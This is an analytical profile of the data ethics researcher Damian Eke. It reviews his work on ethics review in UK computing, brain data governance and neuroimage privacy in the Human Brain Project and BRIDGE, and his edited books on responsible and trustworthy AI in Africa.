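# Damian Okaibedi Eke, data ethics researcher at the University of Nottingham

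## Education, academic posts and early research on ethics review

Damian Okaibedi Eke is a philosopher in the School of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham. His field is data ethics, the study of what is right and wrong in collecting, sharing and using data. Much of his work concerns brain data. He coordinated data governance for the European Union's Human Brain Project and is now a principal investigator of BRIDGE, a brain-data project funded by the Wellcome Trust. He has also co-edited books on artificial intelligence in Africa and belongs to the core research team of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme. He began his career by studying whether British computer scientists should have to put their research through ethics review, and what they thought of that requirement.

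### Education and posts

Eke has a background in philosophy and a PhD in computer ethics from De Montfort University in Leicester, according to the UNGA76 Science Summit's *Damian Eke*, a biographical note for a science meeting held alongside the 2021 UN General Assembly. His public profiles do not list any earlier degree or university. His 2012 doctoral thesis, whose title begins *Investigating the current state of the art on ethics reviews*, dealt with information and communications technology (ICT) research at UK universities.

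By 2015 he was a researcher at De Montfort's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility and had stated an interest in how development projects in poorer countries use ICT. By 2021 he was a research fellow there, attached to the Human Brain Project. An undated Society for Neuroscience event page on Neuronline, *brain data ethical and legal requirements*, lists him as a senior research fellow at the same centre.

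The centre's director in 2015 was Bernd Carsten Stahl, De Montfort's Professor of Critical Research in Technology, who also chaired his faculty's committee on human research ethics. Stahl and Eke were writing papers together that year and still were in 2023, on subjects ranging from animal experiments to ChatGPT. That Stahl was Eke's mentor is a fair inference from his position and their years of joint papers, but Eke's profiles do not list his thesis supervisor.

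Eke most likely moved from De Montfort University to the University of Nottingham between June 2023 and January 2024, after his co-author Stahl. De Montfort was still reporting Eke's work as its own news in June 2023, in *New project to advance responsible sharing of brain data*. *The ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl and Eke, 2024), which went online on 9 September 2023, lists Stahl at both universities but Eke only at De Montfort. *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance* (Ochang, Eke and Stahl, 2023) still listed Eke at De Montfort that November. Journals tend to print the address an author had on submission, so these two papers do not prove that he was still there when they appeared. On 17 January 2024, Nottingham's repository added a copy of *International data governance for neuroscience* (Eke, Bernard and colleagues, 2022), and Eke is the only one of the article's thirteen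 authors whom the repository links to Nottingham.

Sources differ on Eke's job title. He is an "assistant professor" in the Kavli Foundation's *Expanding MRI Research in Africa* and in *Damian Eke*, his profile with the publisher Frontiers, which still lists De Montfort as a second affiliation. He is a "Transitional Assistant Professor" on the University of Nottingham's staff page, *Damian Eke*, and in RAi UK's *Dr. Damian Eke*, which lists him as the university's representative on a board for early-career researchers. The longer title is the better one to use because it comes from his employer.

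### Data ethics, ethics review and responsible innovation

Data ethics draws on moral philosophy, and Ochang and colleagues list four theories in common use. Deontology judges an act by whether it follows duties and rules, regardless of the outcome. Consequentialism judges it by its outcomes, virtue ethics by the character of the person who acts, and social contract theory by the agreements that let people live together. None of these theories settles what a principle such as privacy requires in a given place. Eke, Ogoh and colleagues (2023), in *Time to consider animal data governance*, point out that trust, autonomy, privacy and consent mean different things in different societies.

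In an ethics review, a university or funder checks a research project's ethical risks before allowing it to go ahead. De Montfort University's *Technology, Arts and Culture procedures* are typical. A researcher first completes a screening form. If the answers show that the project needs approval, the researcher submits a full application. If not, staff members keep the form in the project file, while doctoral students' supervisors submit it. Universities may penalise researchers who skip a required review, but only if the work falls within the committee's scope. The principles that committees apply developed out of biomedical research on human subjects, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI.

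In responsible research and innovation (RRI), researchers are expected to anticipate consequences, reflect on their aims, involve the people affected and act on what they learn throughout a project. They are also expected to consider what the finished technology will do once other people have it. An ethics committee, by contrast, usually gives its opinion at the start, based on a written plan.

### The 2015 interview study

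In March 2015, Eke published a journal article on his thesis topic, *Understanding the relevance of ethics reviews of ICT research in UK computing*, with Stahl and Christine Fidler, a principal lecturer in computer informatics at De Montfort. They asked whether researchers in computing departments thought ethics review was relevant to their work, and why. The European Commission had already made ethical standards compulsory for ICT projects under its seventh research programme, but there was little evidence beyond anecdote of what British computing researchers thought of such demands. Some were said to reject ethics review vehemently because they believed nothing they did raised an ethical problem.

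The paper argues that this belief is mistaken, for reasons particular to computing. People can adapt a computer to almost any task, a property the philosopher James Moor called logical malleability, so the uses of a piece of research have no obvious limit. Research can also cause harm by accident, as when NATO scientists mistakenly created a virus that put military secrets on the internet. The paper also mentions research on deep brain stimulation, which might one day expose a person's unspoken thoughts and so raise the question of privacy in a new form.

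The twelve interviewees ranged from senior lecturers to heads of department at various UK universities. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours, and the project went through ethics review before they began. They were probably part of Eke's doctoral work, because the article refers to "the researcher" in the singular and cites a source accessed in October 2010, but it does not confirm this.

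The researchers analysed the transcripts using dialectical hermeneutics. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. Its central idea, which goes back to the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, is that a reader understands a sentence through its words and the words through the sentence, and has to keep moving between the two. Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer added that interpreters always bring prior beliefs to a text, and come to understand it as those beliefs change in response to it. The "dialectical" part is a way of handling disagreement by setting a position (the thesis) against its contrary (the antithesis) and looking for a statement that combines what is right in both (the synthesis).

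The "whole" in this analysis was the relevance of ethics review, and the "parts" were the reasons people gave for or against it. Eke and his co-authors began the analysis with the first interview and used what came up there to develop questions for the next. They then read the transcripts line by line and grouped their findings under six headings, five of which were reasons in favour of ethics review.

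Some participants said that researchers have a moral duty to avoid harm, a legal obligation, and a responsibility to the society whose taxes fund university projects. Others cited trust between developers and users and between researchers and funders; users who learn that developers may build whatever they like without review have reason to be suspicious. A third group saw review as part of risk assessment, but the authors replied that assessing risk is only one part of meeting ethical standards. A few participants mentioned sustainability because they thought review could limit the environmental damage caused by ICT, though the authors conceded that research on that damage was patchy.

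The remaining reason was compliance. These participants valued review only because it satisfied funders and the law and kept them out of court. Eke and his co-authors class those who follow the regulations as rule consequentialists and those who fear litigation as act consequentialists. Neither label fits the answers well. A rule consequentialist obeys a rule because general obedience would do the most good, not because a funder insists, and wanting to avoid a lawsuit is ordinary prudence. The duty heading has a similar problem. Eke and his co-authors define it as valuing review for its own sake, whatever the consequences, but the answer they quote describes review as a means of minimising harm. The five headings are therefore more reliable as a summary of what participants said than as an account of their moral theories.

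A couple of participants disagreed with all of this and saw ethics review only as an impediment to good research. They hesitated when the interviewer raised specific situations unlike those they seemed to know. Drawing on that hesitation and the participants' complaints about delay, the authors accepted that existing procedures were slow, bureaucratic and hard to follow, but attributed the rest of the objection to a lack of knowledge of what ethics and ethics review involve. They concluded that review is relevant, but that clumsy procedures and poor understanding can make it obstruct valid research. They thought clearer, faster procedures and better teaching would persuade more people to accept it, and expected the teaching to require changes to the computing curriculum.

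The concession about procedure is well founded, since the objectors described it themselves. The diagnosis of ignorance is weaker. People may hesitate over an ethics researcher's hard case because they have seen something new, because they are being polite, or because one hard case does not show that their own projects need a committee. The authors did not go back to these participants with a simpler procedure or a course in ethics, so the claim that the objectors would change their minds is an untested prediction.

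Twelve interviews can show what reasons people give and how they express them, but not how common those reasons are. Eke and his co-authors acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative, and that larger policy changes would need a broader inquiry across the branches of computing. They go too far once, when they suggest that the popularity of compliance among their participants may indicate the general opinion of UK computer scientists who favour review. The sample is too small to support that inference.

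Eke addressed sample size again eight years later, in a study of animal data for which he and his colleagues invited 37 researchers and interviewed 12. They defended the number by citing saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. Earlier methodological work had found that saturation can occur by the twelfth interview and that the main themes can emerge by the sixth. Eke and his colleagues described their aim as reasoned insight "rather than objectively generalisable positions". This defence only partly applies to the 2015 paper, which does not claim saturation or explain how its participants were chosen. All of them held established posts, and doctoral students and junior researchers, who also complete ethics forms, might have raised different points. People willing to spend up to two hours discussing ethics review may also think better of it than colleagues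 who would decline.

The authors state openly that Eke began with the belief that ethics review is relevant because it is an obligation every researcher ought to value. This is consistent with their method, under which no one can interpret without prior beliefs, so researchers should state theirs and let readers allow for them. The authors also maintain that Eke's belief changed during the work, as concepts such as trust and compliance led him to new perspectives.

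How far the original belief changed is debatable, since the synthesis keeps it and adds a complaint about paperwork. The paper presents the five favourable reasons as the thesis and the objection as the antithesis, a contradiction to resolve. It therefore never considers the conclusion most damaging to the original belief, that some computing research does not need review. The paper mentions no second reader who coded the transcripts independently, and Stahl, a co-author, chaired an ethics committee. These points do not discredit the reasons collected, which rest on the participants' own words, but the paper's explanation of why people object deserves more caution than its account of what they objected to.

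After arguing that researchers should accept ethics review, the authors ask at the end of the paper whether the prevailing kind of review suits computing at all. In medical research, it is reasonable to assume that society will benefit and that, in most cases, the individual participant will too, so a committee can weigh those benefits against the risk. In ICT research, neither benefit is obvious. The consequences may also be impossible to evaluate in advance, in which case a committee would be approving a plan without knowing its main effects. The authors ask whether the tools of RRI would serve the ICT community better, but leave the question unanswered.

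Stahl had already examined the blind spots of ethics review, then the dominant approach at the European level, and discussed alternatives in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*, a paper that grew out of a European project of 2009 to 2011. Later evidence supports doubts about ethics review, at least on scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many AI and data science projects escape review altogether because committees traditionally look only at research on human subjects, and these projects do not count as a direct intervention in anyone's body or life. Faster review, which Eke and his co-authors proposed in response to objections, would not bring such projects before a committee.

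That gap does not prove that RRI is better, since an approach that relies on researchers' continuing goodwill can fail where a compulsory check would work. The most developed trial of an alternative took place inside the Human Brain Project. *Beyond Research Ethics* describes five years of ethics support there through dialogue with the scientists, and concludes that researchers need not experience ethics as an imposition from outside.

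## Brain data governance in the Human Brain Project and after

Eke coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission funded from 2013 to 2023 to bring neuroscience and computing together. The project had a budget of about €450 million and more than 100 partner organisations. Its planned legacy was EBRAINS, a permanent infrastructure through which scientists share brain data and tools.

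In their 2022 review in *Neuron*, Eke and colleagues define data governance as the principles, procedures, frameworks and policies that keep the handling of data acceptable and responsible from collection to deletion. They distinguish it from data management, although the two are closely connected. For example, formatting and backing up a brain scan is data management, while governance covers the rules about who may download the scan, for what purpose, and who answers for a leak.

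### Governance inside the project

The project's ethics team handled legal compliance, data protection and the ethical side of data governance together. Each scientific subproject had a rapporteur who reported on its ethical issues, and the rapporteurs also sat on a data governance working group. Eke's colleagues in this work included Simisola Akintoye, the project's data protection officer, and George Ogoh, another research fellow. They faced some questions with no settled answer, such as whether a scan becomes anonymous once software has removed the face, and whether the project could release data from genetically modified primates.

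The concept of "responsible data governance" came from four other De Montfort researchers: B. Tyr Fothergill, William Knight, Stahl and Inga Ulnicane. In *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* (2019), they observed that most advice on governing big data came from business. It assumed that managers would impose one policy and that everyone in the organisation shared the same ethics, which was unrealistic for a project spread across many countries. They applied RRI instead, so that ethical, legal and social concerns would shape decisions about data throughout the work. They also criticised the view that patients have a duty to let researchers use their data, arguing that nobody can foresee what later analysis will reveal.

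Eke's main addition was to extend governance beyond a single organisation. The 2019 definition described governance "within a specific organizational context". The *Neuron* review quotes that definition, then gives a broader one without this limit because the review covers data that leave the organisation and country that produced them.

Eke also contributed to *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021), a paper on what would happen to the project's ethics work when the funding ended. He is one of sixteen authors, and those after Stahl are listed alphabetically, so his position does not indicate how much he wrote. They proposed "responsibility by design", which meant building RRI into the organisation, technology and training of EBRAINS. They also wanted it to inform decisions about whether to launch a large project, since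 RRI is usually introduced after those decisions.

Stahl and colleagues acknowledged that, over the previous eight years, legal compliance had tended to crowd out wider reflection, some scientists had seen ethical work as a distraction, and RRI had remained in practice an external imposition on researchers. This last point is hard to reconcile with the more hopeful conclusion of *Beyond Research Ethics*, which came from the same project. Responsibility by design was also untested, and Stahl and colleagues acknowledged that its effects would be hard to measure because they would appear only after the funding had ended.

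### Privacy and the scientific value of brain scans

An MRI scan of the head usually records the face as well as the brain, and software can turn the scan into a recognisable image of the person. Researchers therefore used to remove or blur the face and treat the result as anonymous. Eke was first author, with Aasebø and eleven others, of *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* (2021), which argues that treating these altered scans as anonymous is no longer safe.

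Part of the problem is that European and American laws use different terms for data with identifying details removed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymised data can still be linked to a person using additional information, so the GDPR still protects such data. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, uses the term "de-identification", which lets a hospital keep a code linking the data to the patient. The same scan can therefore fall outside HIPAA's protection and still be personal data in Europe.

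Eke and colleagues describe four ways of disguising a scan, each with a cost:

- Skull-stripping keeps only the brain. It fails fairly often, and it rules out analyses that need the shape of the head, such as tracing electrical signals to their source.
- Face removal is more reliable but cuts away the nose, eyes, cheeks and parts of the skull.
- Face blurring preserves the most data and may carry a higher risk of identification.
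- Face replacement substitutes an average face, which still alters the geometry of the head.

None of them guarantees anonymity. In one experiment the paper cites, face-recognition software identified 28% to 38% of participants after researchers had removed their faces from the scans with popular tools. In another, researchers identified people with 95% accuracy from the pattern of connections between their brain regions alone. But Eke and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to recognise a brain needs another scan of it that is already linked to a name. A reconstructed face is a more practical threat, since photographs are easy to find.

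They conclude that stripping ever more from the images would damage the science without securing privacy. They would rather share useful pseudonymised scans under proper safeguards, including explicit consent, controlled access and data use agreements that bind whoever downloads the data. In 2021, all thirteen databases they examined pseudonymised their scans, but only five combined registration with strong authentication, and only seven had data use agreements that dealt with privacy. One database provided a spreadsheet of participants' dates of birth.

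Consent may be the weakest of these safeguards. *GDPR v Open Neuroimaging*, a later commentary from the University of Malta, argues that consent under the GDPR must be so specific and so easy to withdraw that it cannot support open sharing for unknown future studies. Researchers would usually have to rely on the public interest instead, an option Eke and colleagues also list. But that option depends on national legislation, which some EU countries may not have passed.

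### The 2022 *Neuron* review

The International Brain Initiative is a partnership of large brain research projects, formed at the end of 2017. The *Neuron* review grew out of the initiative's working group on data sharing and standards. Eke was first author, and the corresponding author was Franco Pestilli of the University of Texas at Austin, who became one of his main collaborators. The review covers international data governance (IDG), the standards, ethical principles and laws that apply to data within and across borders.

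Eke and colleagues argue that national rules are inadequate for such data because each country's rules apply only within its borders and are incompatible with those of other countries. In 2019, Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare stopped sharing data with a laboratory run by Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, over GDPR concerns. This disrupted decades of joint work on type 2 diabetes that had used 32,000 DNA samples. The review also cites an estimate by European academies that the GDPR affected about 5,000 collaborations with the National Institutes of Health that year.

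The Finnish case concerned DNA, but brain data raise the same legal problem. Eke and colleagues blame unclear requirements and varied interpretations. Better guidance would have helped in the Finnish case if the institute had misread the law, but not if the law forbade the transfer.

Other conflicts come from the rules themselves. HIPAA protects information about a person for 50 years after death, while the GDPR's protection ends when the person dies. Animal data raise a similar ethical problem. Experiments on monkeys have declined in Europe and the United States but remain common in neuroscience in parts of East Asia. A scientist could run an experiment in a country that allows it and send the data to one that forbids it. The review leaves open whether the second country should accept the data.

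Eke and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Make IDG a priority. Projects should plan for it from the start, as they already plan data management in grant applications, and institutions should set up data governance offices.
2. Develop shared principles, with researchers, funders, journals, civil society groups and people from different cultures taking part.
3. Build practical tools. These would include short guides to sharing data between particular pairs of countries, technical and legal toolkits, a common catalogue of datasets, and a global consortium to maintain standards.
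4. Teach the subject, through university courses, professional certificates and up-to-date training, especially for neuroscientists in poorer countries.

The review moves between harmonizing the rules for brain data and helping researchers work with rules that remain different. In the Kavli Foundation's *Connecting Neuroscience*, Eke said that a framework was needed to "harmonize the currently fragmented data governance ecosystem". Most of the recommendations would serve the second, more modest aim. A guide for sharing data between Finland and the United States could explain both countries' laws, but only governments could reconcile them. The second aim is more achievable, and the review makes a better case for it.

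### A scan that crosses a border

The review divides the life of a dataset into seven stages: collection, processing, curation, archiving, use, sharing and deletion. Suppose a hospital in Italy scans a volunteer's brain and the researchers want to deposit the scan in an archive at an American university.

The consent form used at collection has to mention sharing abroad, because it will be difficult to ask later. The researchers also need a legal basis under the GDPR, which treats the scan as health data and gives it extra protection. During processing, they remove the face from the scan. The American archive may then regard the scan as de-identified, but it is still personal data under European law, so sending it abroad counts as a transfer. The review also describes uncertainty in the other direction. A foreign scientist submitted de-identified human data to an American archive for spinal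 cord research, and the curators could not tell whether the data met HIPAA's standard.

Curation means putting the scan and its description into a standard format. If American staff do this, the two institutions need an agreement before the work starts. Archiving raises questions about who controls the scan, how long the archive will keep it and who pays. Cost matters because one visit by a participant can produce nearly 50 gigabytes of imaging data.

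Sharing the scan requires a decision about who may download it and on what terms. Someone using it may then notice what looks like a tumour but will not know the volunteer's name, so a warning can reach the volunteer only if the Italian hospital has kept the key and there is an agreed procedure. Deletion is the hardest stage to enforce. If the volunteer withdraws, the archive can erase its own copy, but other laboratories may already have downloaded theirs. Most of these problems are much easier to solve before the scan takes place, which is the practical argument for the first recommendation.

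The rules for the transfer have changed since the review. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, which had allowed transfers of personal data to the United States. Researchers could still use standard contractual clauses, but had to assess for each transfer whether American law would allow the recipient to honour them. In July 2023 the European Commission approved a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*.

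In 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the framework. The privacy group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling had major implications for EU-US data transfers. In July, Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose earlier case ended Privacy Shield, announced a lawsuit, according to Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026). Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) that American and European officials said in November they were confident the framework remained valid.

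The gap that Eke and colleagues described has therefore partly closed for now. The framework covers American organisations that sign up to it and fall under certain federal regulators, which leaves out many universities. The Italian researchers in the example would probably still need contractual clauses.

### The studies with Paschal Ochang

The review's second recommendation, shared principles, depends on knowing which principles are already in use. Paschal Ochang, a researcher at De Montfort and later at Nottingham, investigated this with Eke and Stahl and was first author of all three resulting papers.

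Ochang, Stahl and Eke began with a literature review, *The ethical and legal landscape of brain data governance* (2022). They searched the databases Scopus and PubMed and found 230 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they drew 24 principles from the remaining 89 articles. Consent appeared in 45 articles, privacy in 26, trust in 21 and transparency in 14. Only one article dealt with data retention and destruction, and only one with neurorights, a proposed set of human rights protecting the brain and mind.

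These counts show what authors discuss, which may differ from what matters most in practice. They are also less specific to brain data than the title suggests, since only 11 of the 89 articles had titles explicitly about brain data. Only four articles defined data governance, including the 2019 paper by Fothergill and her co-authors. One researcher did the coding, and two with expertise in ethics checked the resulting themes.

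Ochang, Eke and Stahl interviewed 21 neuroscientists by video, for 15 to 20 minutes each, for *Perceptions on the Ethical and Legal Principles that Influence Global Brain Data* (2024). Seven worked in North America, four in Europe, three each in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and one in Australia. Interviewees in every region mentioned privacy and the legal basis for using data, but only those in North America and Europe mentioned trust.

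The most useful finding is that the interviewees described their privacy protections variously as anonymisation, defacing, coding and blinding, and it was unclear whether these meant the same thing. This evidence from working scientists supports the earlier argument about definitions. The regional comparisons are much weaker. Ochang and colleagues treat frequent mention of a principle as a sign that a region gives it priority, but three short interviews, let alone one, cannot represent a continent. They defend the sample by appealing to saturation, as Eke and his colleagues did in the animal-data study. That defence may hold for the group as a whole, but not for each region.

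In a 2023 paper, Ochang and Eke, again with Stahl, reanalysed the same interviews using the ethical theories described earlier, so the results are not independent confirmation. The paper does show disagreements among the interviewees. One European wanted laboratories to keep data for at least ten years so that others could reproduce their results, while a North American doubted that data over ten years old were still useful. Another North American thought the law should limit what people can consent to, because they cannot fully understand what sharing may lead to. A third admitted being more suspicious of foreign data simply because the rules behind them were unfamiliar. Better guidance could ease that suspicion, but it would not settle how long to keep data or how far to trust consent.

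### The burden on researchers

One objection is that scientists already have too many rules. Researchers in the Human Brain Project complained of excessive bureaucracy, and some saw it as an ethical problem itself because it used up resources and restricted their freedom. The interviews contain similar complaints. A North American neuroscientist needed separate ethics approval for data-sharing agreements and said this got worse every year. An African neuroscientist could not get a project approved because a strike had closed the reviewing institution.

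Eke and colleagues reply in the *Neuron* review that the burden already exists and that IDG would reduce it. A researcher who shares data abroad today must separately satisfy journals, archives, the project, the home institution, funders, national laws and international agreements, some of which may conflict. They picture these layers as a weight on the researcher's shoulders and argue that clear guidance and tools would turn them into a foundation to stand on.

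This reply is convincing for the tools. A reliable guide to sharing data between two countries would spare hundreds of laboratories the same legal research, and would most help small institutions without lawyers. The reply is less convincing for the recommendations as a whole, since governance plans in grant applications, new offices and certificates all take time. The review doesn't measure how much time is lost now or how much its proposals would save. The reply also depends on the tools being available before the new requirements take effect.

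### BRIDGE and the African Brain Data Science Academy

The main attempt to build those tools is the Wellcome-funded BRIDGE (Brain Research International Data Governance & Exchange). Its stated long-term goal is a permanent global consortium that would develop and update an international framework for brain and mental health data. This goal closely follows the third recommendation of the *Neuron* review.

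Eke is one of six co-leads listed in the Zurich University of Applied Sciences' project record for *Brain Research International Data Governance & Exchange* (BRIDGE). The others are Pestilli, Ricardo Chavarriaga, Amadi Ihunwo, Thomas Nichols and Fernanda Tovar Moll. The partners are the University of Texas at Austin, the University of the Witwatersrand, Oxford, De Montfort and Brazil's D'Or Institute. The record lists the project as completed, with a budget of $30,029. Both details probably refer only to Zurich's share, since BRIDGE has held workshops on three continents.

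BRIDGE has paid particular attention to regions that the International Brain Initiative left out. When Ochang and his co-authors chose their interviewees, none of the initiative's seven member projects was from Africa or Latin America. BRIDGE held its first regional workshop in Lagos in December 2023 and later held others in Rio de Janeiro and Marrakesh. Differences in law, research ethics and access to technology still make it hard to move African brain data across borders, or even put them online, according to The Transmitter's *Sharing Africa's brain data*. Eke is also involved in the African Brain Data Science Academy, a training initiative that fits the review's call for more teaching in poorer countries.

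In December 2025, more than 50 people attended BRIDGE's second global workshop, in Johannesburg. They included neuroscientists, lawyers, ethicists and people with experience of mental illness. BRIDGE said the meeting would prepare the ground for an international brain coalition, advance several papers and support work on a handbook for researchers who share data within and between countries. The project was in the second of its three years in spring 2025, so its funding should end between mid-2026 and mid-2027. BRIDGE's news list has no entries after the Johannesburg workshop and no announcement of a finished handbook.

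## AI ethics research and two edited books on Africa

Eke was writing about AI while he coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project. He began with AI policy in Europe and the United States and soon turned to Africa, arguing that ethical principles developed elsewhere would have to be adapted to fit African societies. He developed that argument in two books, which he edited with Kutoma Wakunuma and Simisola Akintoye. George Ogoh joined them as an editor of the second. Eke had worked with all three at De Montfort.

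### From AI policy to African narratives

In *Good governance as a response to discontents* (2021), Inga Ulnicane, Eke and three colleagues considered lessons from earlier technologies for AI policy. Ulnicane, one of the De Montfort researchers behind the idea of responsible data governance, led the paper, and Eke was the second author. The team read 49 policy documents issued between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and other groups in Europe and the United States.

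Almost every document called for both ethics and law, but the enthusiasm was mostly for ethics codes. The documents warned that regulation could stifle innovation and that nobody could yet define AI or say what it would be able to do. Ulnicane and colleagues noticed that the same warnings might apply to ethics codes but were rarely raised about them. They also cited scholars who suspect companies of promoting voluntary codes to delay binding law.

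They drew six lessons from research on other new technologies. Governments should share decisions with civil society as well as business, and make sure better-funded business interests do not dominate the discussion. The state should do more than correct markets, for instance by reducing harms and mediating between groups. Policy should aim at social problems such as climate change as well as growth, and countries should cooperate on AI instead of treating it as a race.

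The other two lessons were to build on computing ethics and on RRI. AI ethics had borrowed its principles from medicine, but Ulnicane and colleagues objected that the benefits of AI are less certain than those of medical research. Eke, Stahl and Fidler had made a similar point about ICT in 2015.

The paper is a survey of ideas. It mentions that researchers have applied responsible innovation to nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but gives no case in which the approach prevented a harm. It also notes that most national AI strategies at the time came from Europe, North America and the major Asian economies.

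In *Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa* (2022), Eke and Ogoh asked why African narratives were missing from research on AI narratives. These are the ways a society imagines and talks about intelligent machines, from ancient myths to science fiction and news reports. Researchers at Cambridge and the Royal Society had studied how such narratives influence public expectations of AI, but mostly used examples from the Global North, the world's richer countries.

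They put the question to 16 people in a one-hour online session at the Mozilla Festival, a technology event, in March 2021. The explanations included thin media coverage, weak science education, too few prominent African voices in AI and no shared record of African research. Eke and Ogoh called the omission a form of epistemic injustice, which means unfairly discounting someone as a source of knowledge. They recommended basing AI ethics in Africa on African principles and bringing more African voices into the global debate, but considered science education the most urgent need.

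An hour with 16 people who had chosen a session on "forgotten narratives" can produce ideas, but it cannot show why Africa is missing from the debate. Eke and Ogoh may be right that African narratives have been forgotten, but a bigger problem is that the paper does not contain a single African story about intelligent machines. Participants asked whether Africa had early fiction about what machines could be or do, and the paper leaves the question open. The Ethics Blog (2022), based at Uppsala University, drew attention to the paper that October.

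After ChatGPT was released, Eke returned to the ethics of university work. In *ChatGPT and the rise of generative AI* (2023), which he wrote alone, he reviewed the arguments about whether generative AI threatens academic integrity. He concluded that it could revolutionise academia, but that how people used it could also undermine academic integrity. Universities would need to work with others to reduce that risk, he argued. The paper came out less than three months after ChatGPT, too early for much evidence of how students were using it. Eke later wrote *The ethics of ChatGPT* with Stahl, and a 2024 paper on generative AI in Africa with Wakunuma.

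### The co-editors

Wakunuma is an associate professor in information systems at De Montfort. She studies the social and ethical effects of digital technology in richer and poorer countries, including its effects on women. In 2021 she was first author of a paper arguing that responsible innovation, an idea from the Global North, should take account of community initiatives and indigenous knowledge. The first book builds on that argument.

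Akintoye brought expertise in data protection law. She taught law at De Montfort and was an associate professor at Northumbria University by 2025. Ogoh works on data protection and the ethics of new technologies. Like Eke, he moved to Nottingham, where he is a senior research fellow. He co-wrote a chapter of the first book and co-edited the second.

In the second book's acknowledgements, the four editors call Stahl "a special mentor to all of us". This confirms that he mentored Eke, but not that he supervised the thesis.

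### *Responsible AI in Africa*

In *Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye (2023) want African values, interests and expectations to shape the AI that Africans use. They draw on a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found eleven recurring principles, such as transparency and fairness. The editors point out that none of the guidelines came from Africa or addressed African conditions. They also cite a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with about $7 trillion going to China and $1.2 trillion to Africa, Oceania and the poorer Asian markets combined.

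The nine contributions cover philosophy, policy and specific uses of AI. Tom Kwanya, of the Technical University of Kenya, studied what Kenyan data scientists thought about working alongside robots. Favour Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye found that most chatbots used by Nigerian commercial banks appeared female, and thought this would reinforce stereotypes. Stahl, Ogoh and two colleagues analysed how North African governments dealt with ethics in their AI strategies.

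Two contributors warned against treating Africa as a single place. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Vienna philosopher who wrote the foreword, pointed to the continent's 1,500 to 2,000 languages and said African ethics "is not one thing". Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, called it risky to speak of Africa as homogeneous, but did so to make some general observations.

Eke co-wrote the introduction and, with Wakunuma and the Zambian-born computing scientist Schmidt Chintu, a chapter on the future of responsible AI in Africa. The chapter lists AI systems already in use in nine areas, including health and farming. In Nigeria, RxAll helps pharmacies and patients detect counterfeit medicines. In Cameroon, Agrix Tech helps farmers identify crop diseases. Rwanda used robots donated by the United Nations to check temperatures and deliver medicine during the COVID-19 pandemic.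 For many of these systems, the chapter cites only the company's own website, which can show what the company offers but not how well its product works.

Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma then argue that whoever controls the data and algorithms controls what AI does. If companies in the Global North own both, Africans will depend on systems built around other people's interests. They compare this with COVID-19 vaccines, where the owners of the intellectual property kept control of supply while poorer countries waited for doses.

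They propose three steps. Africans should decide what they want AI to do for them. They should identify the values it ought to respect, such as *ubuntu* ("I am because we are") and *ujamaa*, which the authors translate as the spirit of brotherhood. They should also involve people from different countries, professions and social backgrounds in designing it. The authors want AI "developed with African data and culturally sensitive algorithms".

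Facial recognition shows why this is not enough. The chapter praises a Ghanaian company for training its software on more diverse data so that it recognises black faces accurately. It also describes concerns about Kenyan police using facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei, and reports that Uganda's government bought similar technology to spy on opponents. Better data would make such surveillance more effective. The authors mention the shortage of regulation in Kenya, but none of their three steps sets a legal limit on how a government may use an accurate system.

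### *Trustworthy AI* and the EU's seven requirements

The second book came out in March 2025. Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, begin with the guidelines that a European Commission expert group issued in 2019. These set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency, meaning that people can make their own decisions and supervise the system
- safety and technical reliability
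- protection of privacy and proper governance of data
- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

The editors started there because European rules often spread to other regions, as the GDPR did, and the EU had just adopted its AI Act. They wanted African governments to avoid copying the Act blindly. They accept all seven requirements but argue that European values shaped them, so Africans may interpret them differently. They also consider the list incomplete, arguing that AI in Africa must be usable, accessible, affordable, adaptable to local conditions and free of colonial tendencies. The final chapter develops this last requirement.

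The editors distinguish trustworthy AI from responsible AI, the subject of their first book. Responsible AI is about the people and institutions that design, build and deploy a system, and the principles that assign responsibility to them. Trustworthy AI is about the practical requirements a system must meet before people in a given setting have reason to trust it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read X-rays. The principle that the hospital must answer for mistakes belongs to responsible AI. Testing the system on local patients and giving them a way to complain would help make it trustworthy.

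The editors say the two ideas complement each other, with responsible AI providing the theory and trustworthy AI putting it into practice. The distinction is useful, but they do not keep to it. They assign ethical principles to responsible AI, yet also include principles in their definition of trustworthy AI. Several of the EU's requirements, such as fairness and accountability, are also as general as anything in the first book.

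### Trust and privacy in African communities

The editors expect differences mainly because they see trust in African societies as relational. They argue that many of these societies tie a person's identity and well-being to the community's. Trust holds the community together, and people earn it by being reliable, open and fair and by acting for the common good. For AI, this means asking whether a system preserves harmony in the community as well as whether it serves its user. The editors add that some people may distrust AI if it seems to conflict with their beliefs about spirits or ancestors.

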